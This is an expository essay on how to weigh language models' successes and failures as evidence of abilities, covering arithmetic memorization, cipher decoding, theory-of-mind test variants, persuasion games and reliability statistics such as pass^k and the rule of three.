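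A memorizer could do better than guess at random, however. It could estimate the size of the answer from 200 × 300 and get the last digit from 3 × 1. Real models' errors suggest they may be doing something between guessing and long multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, they usually still got its parity (whether it was odd or even) right. Errors in the higher digits were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. A random guess would get the parity right only half the time, and random slips in long multiplication would have no obvious reason to preserve it. Bolton and colleagues think these models track a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself.

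### Where the odds should start

Likelihood ratios determine how far to move the odds, but we also need to choose the starting odds, called priors. The table shows how three people with different priors would respond to the machine's failure on 213 × 261.

| Odds of G to M before the failure | After it, if G fails 1% of the time | After it, if G fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1 to 11 | 5.5 to 1 |
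| 1 to 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1.65 |
| 1 to 9 | 1 to 891 | 1 to 15 |

If a general method would rarely fail, all three end up thinking the machine has probably memorized its answers. If a general method would often fail, they disagree almost as much as before. People who keep arguing about one failure may therefore agree about what happened and differ only in their priors. If so, they need a test that better distinguishes memorization from a general method.

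Ullman favours a sceptical prior because people readily see minds where there are none. McCoy and colleagues give a reason that also applies to arithmetic. They think we should expect a language model to be shaped by its training, which mainly consisted of predicting the next word of internet text. Storing common answers helps with that whether or not the model also has a method for working out rare ones.

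If a model has to predict many of the 810,000 products of three-digit numbers, a general method may be easier to learn than a table of answers. People's tendency to see minds in things affects how they judge a machine's answers, not how the machine produces them, so it is a better reason to design tests carefully than to assume that the machine lacks an ability. Researchers can also be biased in the other direction, as Millière and Rathkopf complain.

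Sceptics should also not count the abundance of worked examples in the training text twice, once to set low starting odds for G and again to treat every success as probably familiar. The chance that an item is familiar already affects the likelihood ratio, so they need separate evidence to lower the starting odds as well.

A sceptical prior matters less if the test is good. Somebody who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a general method should favour it by almost 10 to 1 after two successes on items that are certainly unfamiliar, because each success multiplies the odds by 99. A sceptic could still reply that the model has only a partial method. Distinguishing that from a general method takes more items, or better-chosen ones.

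### Failures found by searching

A tester who tries enough items can find a failure even in a very good model. If the model slips on 1% of items, a tester who tries 100 has about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. If the tester reports only that the model failed on an unfamiliar item, the strength of that evidence depends on how many items they tried.

| Unfamiliar items tried | Chance of at least one failure on G | How strongly the report favours M |
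|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 500 | 99% | 1 to 1 |

The problem comes from leaving out the successes. If a tester tried 100 unfamiliar items and reported 99 successes along with the failure, the results would be overwhelming evidence against M, since a memorizer would get only about one right. With the full record, we don't need to allow separately for the search.

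Ullman doesn't list every case he tried. He says that GPT-3.5's answer depended strongly on whether the character read the label at the end of the story, but he gives only one example of this effect. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for his whole set of attempts without knowing how many there were and how many the model got right.

One remedy is to use the search only to find a suspected weakness and then test that weakness on new items. A model with a 1% slip rate still has only a 1% chance of failing the next new item, however long the search took. The attacker kept beating KataGo in new games, so the attack isn't weak evidence even though it came from an extensive search.

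Researchers can also predict the failures in advance. McCoy and colleagues worked out which tasks should be difficult for a next-word predictor before they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because they chose tasks on which they expected errors, the models' scores are a poor guide to how often they fail in ordinary use. But McCoy and colleagues claimed only that models would do worse on some versions of a task than on others, and equal performance on both versions would have proved them wrong.

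### Twenty wrong answers to the same question

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several results when the results are independent, but we shouldn't assume that repeated failures on the same problem are. If a machine answers 213 × 261 wrongly twenty times out of twenty, and each failure alone favours M by 99 to 1, multiplying gives a combined ratio of 99^20, or about 8 × 10^39, which could greatly overstate the evidence for M.

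This is a mistake, because the twenty answers are not independent. If the model slipped independently 1% of the time, the chance of twenty slips in a row would be 1 in 10^40, so something about this question must be causing the failure. But if G is true, the cause could be a lasting obstacle, such as a lack of room to compute, which would probably block all twenty attempts.

Suppose that, on G, one unfamiliar item in a thousand has an obstacle of this kind. The probability of twenty failures on G is then about 0.1%. On M, if the machine guesses afresh each time with a 1% chance of success, the probability is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The ratio is about 800 to 1, which is stronger than the 99 to 1 for a single failure but far weaker than 10^39. If one item in ten has a lasting obstacle, the ratio is only 8 to 1. The value of repeating the question therefore depends on how common such obstacles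 are, and we can't learn that by repeating it. We have to remove the suspected obstacle or try other items. Repetition is even less useful if the tester has set the model to always choose its most probable next word, because it will then give nearly the same answer every time.

Pooling results over several items can hide the difference between slips and lasting failures. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered five letter-counting questions 100 times each. When they reasoned at length, they got 2,980 of 3,000 answers right. Two Claude models made no mistakes, so the other four made all 20 errors in 2,000 answers, a rate of 1%. Those errors could be occasional slips spread across all four models and all five questions, or they could all come from one model failing one question 20 times out of 100. We need the counts for each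 model and question, which the study also reports, to tell which is the case.

Different items can also share a cause of failure. If a machine can't compute any product that needs more than eight steps, its failures on fifty such products are evidence of one limit, so multiplying fifty ratios would greatly exaggerate the case against G.

### Real likelihoods from ciphers

The success rates for the multiplying machine were invented, but researchers have measured comparable rates with ciphers. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". A general decoding method works for all 25 possible shifts, but some shifts are much more common in online text. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and rot-1 and rot-3 often appear in explanations of ciphers.

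McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift they had used, gave it an example, and asked it to decode 100 sentences without writing out any steps. It decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1 and 76% in rot-3, but only 2% in rot-2. It decoded at least half in rot-13 and fewer than 3% with each of the remaining shifts.

A general method that worked about 80% of the time on rot-1 and rot-3 should fail on only about 20% of rot-2 sentences. If GPT-4 had learned to decode only the common shifts, it should fail on nearly all rot-2 sentences. Each failure favours this second explanation by about 5 to 1. We can't multiply the ratios for all 98 failures, because the sentences share a cipher and a single obstacle could have caused many of the failures. But it is hard to think of an obstacle that would block a shift of two and not a shift of three, so the failures are strong evidence that GPT-4 was not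 using a general method when it had to answer immediately.

GPT-4 probably wasn't recalling whole answers, since few of these sentences are likely to have appeared online in coded form. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized the coded forms of particular words. That would help to explain why it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences in rot-13 but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a shuffled order. GPT-4 seems to have had a partial method that worked for a few shifts and did best on text to which it would have assigned a high probability anyway.

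The same hypothesis also correctly predicted where there would be no gap. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in a large sample of web text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. If GPT-4 were bad at reverse sorting in general, it should also have done worse on descending numbers.

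In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) let models decode single words one letter at a time before giving a final answer. They compared four ways a model might be doing the task.

| How the model decodes | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| It follows the exact rule | Perfect scores for every shift |
| It follows the rule but sometimes makes errors | Scores fall as the number of places to move increases |
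| It has memorized common ciphers | Scores are much higher for rot-13 |
| It favours probable answers | Scores are higher for common words than for nonsense |

Rot-13 is especially useful for telling these hypotheses apart. A model can decode rot-25 by moving each letter one place forward instead of 25 back, so 13 is the largest shift it ever needs to make. A method with random errors should therefore do worst on rot-13, while a model that has memorized common ciphers should do best on it.

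The scores of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 generally fell as the letters had to move further and recovered for the largest shifts, as expected from a method that makes errors. But they also rose sharply at rot-13, and were higher for words such as "mariner" than for strings such as "xcbrouw". In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. In a statistical analysis of its answers, memorization, the probability of the answer and the number of places to move each had an effect. GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the reasoning that decoding requires.

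The written steps also show how misleading a right or wrong answer can be. Prabhakar and colleagues give results for 100 words of each kind:

| Cipher and type of word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| Rot-4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
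| Rot-4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

GPT-4 gave 70 right answers on probable words in rot-13, but for 55 of them its steps had spelled something else. It had corrected its mistakes by giving a more likely word, or perhaps by recalling the answer directly, so these successes are poor evidence that it could carry out the method. On improbable words in rot-4, by contrast, GPT-4 worked out all the letters correctly for 21 words and then gave a different final answer for 14 of them. The final answers alone would therefore underestimate how often the method worked.

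Some of GPT-4's errors in the steps were also systematic. To decode a shift of 20, a model can move each letter 20 places back or six places forward. GPT-4 sometimes used the number for one direction while moving in the other. Errors like these may recur across many words with the same shift, so we shouldn't treat them as independent.

### Ciphers and reasoning models

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3%. O1 scored 100% and 99.9% on the same two tasks.

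Scores this close to perfect show little about whether the rare task is still harder, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the hidden text was less probable. Even where its scores were equal, it sometimes wrote much more hidden reasoning for the rare task, as it did for the second-letter acronyms. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable text to 92% for the most probable.

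Two benchmarks from 2025 also suggest that reasoning models rely less on familiar ciphers. *CipherBank* gave models three examples of a cipher, and in a second test also told them which algorithm it used. Knowing the algorithm raised the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 by 31.8 points and that of o1-mini by 14.5, but the scores of the Claude and Gemini chat models by only 5.3 and 2.0. This information should help a model that can carry out a given rule much more than one that depends on having seen similar coded text. The size of the gain is therefore better evidence about the method than the score alone, although a model could also gain little because it already knew which cipher it was.

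*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes the Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is no harder than a shift cipher but is rarer in training text. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, and the paper presents this as a sign that reasoning models generalize better to new substitutions. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did better than both, so training a model to reason can't be the only way to improve on rare ciphers.

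## Does a failure cancel the evidence of earlier successes?

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can weaken a conclusion. Suppose a wall looks red, so you conclude that it is red. If the painter then tells you it is white, you have a reason to think your conclusion is false. Pollock called this a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have no reason to think it is any other colour, because red walls also look red under a red lamp. But its red appearance is no longer much evidence that it is red. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

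A model's failure can rebut the claim that it has an ability. It can also show that the earlier successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. Imagine a driverless car completes a driving test twenty times without a mistake. The next time, the examiner closes one street, and the car drives into the barrier. It turns out engineers had recorded a person driving the usual route, and the car was replaying that person's movements.

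Counting any of the car's twenty successes as evidence that it can drive assumes that anything able to drive the test route can also drive elsewhere. The crash shows that this is false of the car, so it undermines all twenty successes, which would easily outweigh one failure if each were separate evidence. This also answers Ullman's imaginary objector, who would weigh twenty successes against a single failure. The test is still good for people, since hardly anybody could drive one route perfectly without having learned to drive.

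### When one habit explains both answers

Sam's only reason to expect chocolate in the bag of popcorn is the label, but GPT-3.5 gave almost as high a probability to her expecting chocolate in a version of the story where she could not read. Its right answer to the original story is therefore poor evidence that it had worked out what Sam learned from the label. GPT-3.5 would give both answers if it simply tended to complete such stories with the word on the label.

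A failure undercuts a success only if the two plausibly have a common explanation. If a model fails a story about what five people believe about each other's beliefs, we learn little about how it solved the story of Sally's marble, because the failure doesn't point to any shortcut that would have worked for Sally. Similarly, if GPT-3.5 had failed with the transparent bag only because it didn't know the word "transparent", its answer would have been a sensible one to a story it had misread. Its earlier successes would then keep their value. (Pi and colleagues found that explaining the word made no difference.)

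A failure also usually undercuts only part of the evidence from earlier successes. A habit of trusting labels can't explain why GPT-3.5 switched to "popcorn" once Sam had looked inside the bag, or how GPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's later tasks, which included true-belief controls. Even if a failure cancelled all the evidence from the successes, we would only return to what we believed before the test. Ullman started with a strong presumption that the model lacks theory of mind, but someone who started undecided would still be undecided.

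The argument assumes that people who pass the standard story would rarely fail a close variant. Hu and colleagues point out that this is only roughly true, because people in Strachan and colleagues' study also had trouble with altered stories, though significantly less than models did. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on the same items instead of assuming they would get everything right.

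### Kosinski's dilemma and Block's machine

Kosinski presented his results as a dilemma. In Ullman's paraphrase, we must either accept that the standard tests measure theory of mind and concede that language models now have it, or deny that models have it and re-examine the tests, perhaps giving them up. Kosinski himself accepted the tests.

Ullman's first reply was that the models of 2023 did not really pass, so the dilemma was premature. He thought later models might pass both the classic stories and his variants, but that even then we could trust the tests for people and doubt the models, for the same reason that we can ignore a recorded "have a nice day".

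Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead rather than the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we could deny that it recognizes itself and still count the test as evidence about children.

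The robot is an easy case because we know its program. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model answers a story about Sam, so a sceptic can't assume that it resembles the robot. Testing a variant can supply some of the missing evidence. If we painted a red dot on a wall and the robot touched its forehead, we would have good reason to doubt what its earlier success showed, even without reading the program.

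Ullman cites a 1981 paper in which the philosopher Ned Block made the general argument. Block was arguing against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. He imagined that programmers had written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

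Since the list covers every sensible conversation, no variant would make this machine fail. We could discount its successes only by finding out how it works. Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle. Nobody could build one, because even with just ten sensible things to say at each of 40 turns, the list would need 10^40 conversations. A language model that handles long, new conversations can't have stored them all.

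But a shortcut can be much smaller than a list. The rule "people look for things where they left them" gives the right answer in every ordinary version of the Sally story. In another example, from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

### Potemkin understanding

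In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to tests of concepts in general. An exam can't ask about every use of a concept, so it relies on what they call keystone questions, which a person would be very unlikely to answer correctly without understanding the concept. For example, if somebody can clearly explain what a haiku is, we trust that they understand haikus.

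Keystone questions work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions reveal them. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the same questions are valid for a model only if it misunderstands things as people do. A model that misunderstands in some other way could explain a haiku perfectly but be unable to write or recognize one. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

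They looked for it with a benchmark covering three domains and with a more general procedure that estimates the minimum rate at which it occurs. According to MIT's *LIDS Tea Talk* notice for a talk by Mancoridis, they found it across all the models, tasks and domains. They also found that models were often incoherent, producing an example of a concept and then denying that it was one.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people can also define things they can't apply. This is a serious objection, because if many people who can define a haiku would still miscount the syllables, the definition isn't a keystone question even for people. The post also criticizes reporting failures as 2 × (1 − accuracy). This formula reasonably gives pure guessing on a yes-or-no question a score of 1, but a model that is right 75% of the time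 scores 0.5, which a reader could easily take to mean that it fails half the time.

The post is more favourable to the measure of incoherence, which compares a model with itself and so doesn't depend on how people misunderstand things. But a person can also write a bad haiku and then notice that one line is too long, so a mismatch between producing and judging examples may only mean that the model is better at judging.

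### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu and colleagues think researchers keep disagreeing about theory of mind partly because they ask different questions. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by some mental process f. A model that reads about the same action infers M′ by a process f′. We can ask whether M′ = M, meaning that the model gives the same answers as people, or whether f′ = f, meaning that it reaches its answers in the same way.

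A still stronger claim is that f′ = f and that this process is a theory, meaning a general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The reasoner would explain what somebody did by working backwards from the action to the beliefs and desires that led to it. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People might instead imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states more directly from what they see.

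According to Hu and colleagues, most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, and most denials rest on altered stories that suggest a different process. Both sides could be right. A later failure cannot refute the claim that GPT-3.5 solved 37 of Kosinski's 40 original tasks, but it can weaken those successes as evidence for broader claims about how the model reasons or how it would do on untried stories.

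Hu and colleagues would rather study the process, because there are too many social situations to test one by one. Any test still has to measure behaviour, so they favour tests that change the situation while keeping the principle the same. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a model can train on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, while the test scenes have a barrier with a hole in it.

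### Walking to a basket and waiting for a film

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to test whether GPT-4o has a single theory of how minds work, whether or not it is the one people have. In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o was told what the containers held, what Jason believed they held and which fruit he liked, and it predicted which container he would open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations (9 × 9 × 3).

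Jason should open the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better, so "box" is the right prediction 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched rules based on beliefs, desires and effort better than they matched simpler rules, including one that always predicted the box. By itself, this result looks like good evidence for theory of mind.

The second setting has a different story but the same structure, so every situation with Jason has an exact counterpart in it. A character at a film festival can go to a screening in 5 minutes or one in 90 minutes, and each film is action, romance or both. If GPT-4o applied one theory to both settings, its answers in one should almost perfectly predict its answers in the other.

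| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Both beliefs and likes | 0.39 |

These correlations weaken the first result as evidence for a general theory. They weaken it less for GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs, which were fairly similar in both settings.

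However, the two settings may be less equivalent than their structure suggests. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps for an orange, so a sensible person might also make different predictions. Muchovej and colleagues think the difference between walking and waiting probably explains why GPT-4o agreed less closely with the rules in the second setting.

Their last experiment avoids this problem by comparing answers within one setting. Suppose GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges. If we then tell it that Jason likes oranges, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. The inference only has to be consistent with the prediction, not correct. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect consistency in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect consistency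 doesn't show that, and people might fall short too. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024.

### Altered stories and reasoning models

De Haan and colleagues tested their new versions of Ullman's variants on four reasoning models and on Claude with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. A model got a full point for a right answer with sound reasoning and half a point for coming close or correcting itself. The table shows the total scores.

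| Model | Misleading labels (out of 8) | Character hears about the move (out of 2) | Transparent containers, object moved (out of 2) | Object on a container, not in it (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, no reasoning | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

De Haan and colleagues think that training to reason mainly helps models find answers they could already reach. If so, the earlier successes regain some of their value as evidence, since an older model may have had the skill but been easily thrown off by an odd prompt. In their example, Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes there are shoes in the box, then changed its answer when they asked "Why?" But that question also hints that something was wrong with the first answer, and only one other answer was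 plausible.

The two kinds of story the models nearly always failed are harder to interpret. In one, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. In its written reasoning, Claude calls this a "classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest, although he could see the flower on the suitcase when he came back. This looks like the shortcut Ullman suspected, and it casts some doubt on Claude's right answers to ordinary false-belief stories. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene, and they warn that written reasoning doesn't always reveal how a model reached its answer.

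They also reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded set of Sally-type stories, some where the character has a false belief and some where the belief is true.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

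With more reasoning, o3-mini went from 62.5% to nearly perfect on false beliefs, but its average didn't change, because it got correspondingly worse on true beliefs. It seems to have become more likely to answer that the character is mistaken. Anyone who gave it only the false-belief stories would have concluded that its theory of mind had improved dramatically. The full version of o1, by contrast, improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs with more reasoning and stayed above 95% on false ones.

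Success on altered stories may be weaker evidence of ability if the model has learned from published variants, as Ullman feared. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding the correct answer to a multiplication program's look-up table each time it gets a problem wrong, which raises its score without making it able to multiply. A company could also train its model on questions that testers have typed into its chatbot, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

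De Haan and colleagues' new wording prevents models from repeating published answers, but Ullman's principles had been public for almost three years, so models could have learned them in training. However, Ullman published all his variants together, and the newer models still fail two of them. If publication were enough to teach the answers, they should pass those too. Some variants may appear more often in training text, though, since later papers, including Hu and colleagues', reprint the story about the transparent bag.

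### Persuading a bot and persuading people

All these tests ask a model to answer questions about a character as an observer. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use what somebody believes and wants to change that person's choice. In its game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader wins by revealing the right two, but revealing everything leads the target to choose a different proposal.

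The target was a simple bot that answered questions truthfully and never volunteered anything. The persuader could see what the bot knew and wanted in one condition, but had to ask in the other. When the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When it was hidden, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance, which the researchers put at 10%. The model often revealed facts without first asking what the bot knew or wanted.

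Failing to ask questions does little to undercut a model's successes on false-belief stories, because it can't explain how the model got the answers about Sally right. It counts more directly against the claim that o1-preview can plan how to change somebody's mind. But the model won 80% of 20 games with hidden information when the researchers made it choose at each turn between asking a question and revealing information, so it could use the answers once it had them. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is part of theory of mind. Their argument raises the same question as the missing step in the stories about transparent containers.

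The human results also need explaining, since participants did no better when they could see everything they needed to know. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't fully understand the instructions.

The bot's unhelpfulness might also have put models at a disadvantage. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the game with o3, a newer model, and later replaced the bot with people. Some of these people played with values the researchers had assigned, and others used their own.

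| Target | What the target knows and wants | o3 won | People won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against human targets, o3's lead was significant only when the information was visible, and the 94% comes from 18 games. But when o3 had to find out for itself what its target knew and wanted, it clearly did much better at persuading people than at persuading the bot.

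This could suggest that o3 had the ability all along and the bot had concealed it. To check, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had received the same facts as the people with assigned values. o3 would have won only 2% of the games with hidden information. It had asked these people an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, and had told them a lot. People sometimes volunteered what they wanted to know, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good to them.

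So o3's success with people is weak evidence that it was planning around their beliefs. The human persuaders' success is weak evidence too, since they won 34% of those games but would also have won only 2% against the bot. When they did play against the bot, they won 29% of games with hidden information, while o3 won 6%. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that people can plan around what somebody else knows and wants, but acknowledge that o3's failure could also reflect trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of information.

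## What does a mixed record of successes and failures license?

Most models end up with a mixed record after long testing. People usually quote the percentage of right answers, but it doesn't show whether the wrong answers are scattered or all of one kind, which affects what we can claim about the model.

### Two models that are right 90% of the time

Suppose a company tries out two models, SCATTER and GAP, for entering documents in its accounts. Each gets 90% right. SCATTER's errors are random. Each time it enters a document of any kind, it has a 10% chance of getting the amount wrong. One document in ten is a credit note, and GAP gets all of these wrong because it enters the refund as a charge. It gets every ordinary bill right.

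After one run, the scores are identical. If each model processes every document eight times, the difference is obvious.

| Share of documents | SCATTER | GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first try | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all eight tries | 43% (0.9^8) | 90% |
| Right at least once in eight tries | over 99.99% (1 − 0.1^8) | 90% |

Pass^k is the share of items a model solves on all k tries, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once. If pass@k is much higher than pass^k, many of the errors are slips. If the two are equal, the model fails on the same items every time. The company could find this out with fewer runs by rerunning only the failed documents. SCATTER would get about nine in ten of them right the second time, and GAP would get none right.

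By itself, pass@k supports little more than an existence claim, because with enough tries even a weak model can score well on it.

SCATTER's record supports the claim that it is 90% reliable on every kind of document, but the company can't count on it for any particular document. It may well have a sound procedure that it sometimes carries out badly. GAP's record supports the claims that it always gets ordinary bills right and that it can't handle credit notes under these conditions. Its 90% score holds only for this mix of documents. If credit notes rose to 30% of the total, GAP's score would fall to 70%, while SCATTER's would stay at 90%.

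The remedies differ too. If the company runs SCATTER five times on each document, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Repeated runs don't help GAP, but if a clerk handles all the credit notes, GAP's work on the other documents needs no correction.

However, repeated runs show only that a failure recurs. Another model might always fail on the same tenth of the documents without anyone knowing what those documents have in common. Its results over eight tries would look just like GAP's, but the company wouldn't know which documents to give the clerk. Someone would have to look through the failures, guess at a shared feature, and test the guess on new documents.

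Real models often behave more like SCATTER than a single score suggests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding facts online, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

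Their measure of consistency for one task is

(2p − 1)^2,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. They average it over all the tasks. With enough runs, SCATTER would score 0.64 and GAP would score 1. A model that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy next to it.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off random word choice for every model that allowed it. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers think large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but small models might also score well on consistency by failing the same hard tasks every time.

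Each task also came with five rewordings of its instructions. Most models handled deliberately broken tools well, but some lost much more accuracy than others when only the wording changed. A claim about reliability should therefore cover a range of wordings, unless users will always type the same one.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Even a model that has never failed may have a failure rate that matters. If a model fails on 3% of items, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.97^100, or about 5%, and the chance is smaller at higher failure rates. After 100 successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3%, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n items without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a failure.

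One failure in 100 items, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 3% to about 4.7%, so a single failure makes little difference to a claim about a success rate.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession answers a different question, how likely the model is to get the next item right. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the probability after s successes in n trials is

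(s + 1)/(n + 2).

After 100 successes in 100 trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the model will get the next item right at 101/102, or about 99%. But on the same assumptions, the chance that it will get the next 100 items all right is only 101/201, or about half, and for the next million it is about 1 in 10,000. A modest record without failures therefore can't make it probable that the model will get every item in a large domain right. Someone who thought from the start that the model might have a perfect method would get a higher figure, but part of their confidence would come from that starting view.

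Both rules assume that the tested items are independent and come from the same range as the items the claim covers. For example, KataGo's long run of victories poorly predicted its results in games where the opponent chose the positions.

A recent clean record on cryptic crosswords shows how much these assumptions matter. *Darmok* (2026) tested models on seven whole championship puzzles, three times each. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 made no errors in any run that produced a complete answer. If every puzzle had 30 clues, that is up to 630 right answers per model, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% wrong. But only 210 of those clues would be different, and counting each once raises the limit to 1.4%. The answers also share letters, so getting one right makes the ones that cross it easier. If we count whole puzzles instead, a clean record on seven is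 compatible with an error in as many as 35% of puzzles (0.65^7 is about 5%).

The record also leaves out incomplete runs. Some runs by Gemini models reached the output length limit before the answer began and scored 0 out of 30. With a higher limit, all nine runs on the three hardest puzzles finished, and 268 of 270 answers were right. Excluding incomplete runs probably excludes the puzzles that give a model the most trouble. The clean record covers only standard 15 × 15 grids. On denser puzzles with rarer words, the researchers got more reliable results from a system that worked clue by clue.

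### When an average hides a pattern

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, who also worked on the cipher tests, trained a small neural network to learn artificial languages from examples. In one of these languages, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in "aabb". They scored the network on the 25 most frequent strings and reported that it did about as well as a program that works out the grammar by Bayesian inference.

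Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, tested the network on strings with up to 1,000 a's. After training on 1,000 examples, it had a perfect score on the frequent strings but could match the number of a's only up to 38. After 100,000 examples, the limit rose to 45. On longer strings, it always predicted the end of the string too early.

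The perfect score accurately reflected how the network handles the strings the grammar usually produces. The grammar has a one in three chance of ending a string at each step, so only about one string in 84 million has more than 45 a's. But the score was misleading evidence that the network had learned to count, because a counting method would work at any length. Well and colleagues note that networks of this type can represent a counter, so the network's design probably didn't cause the failure.

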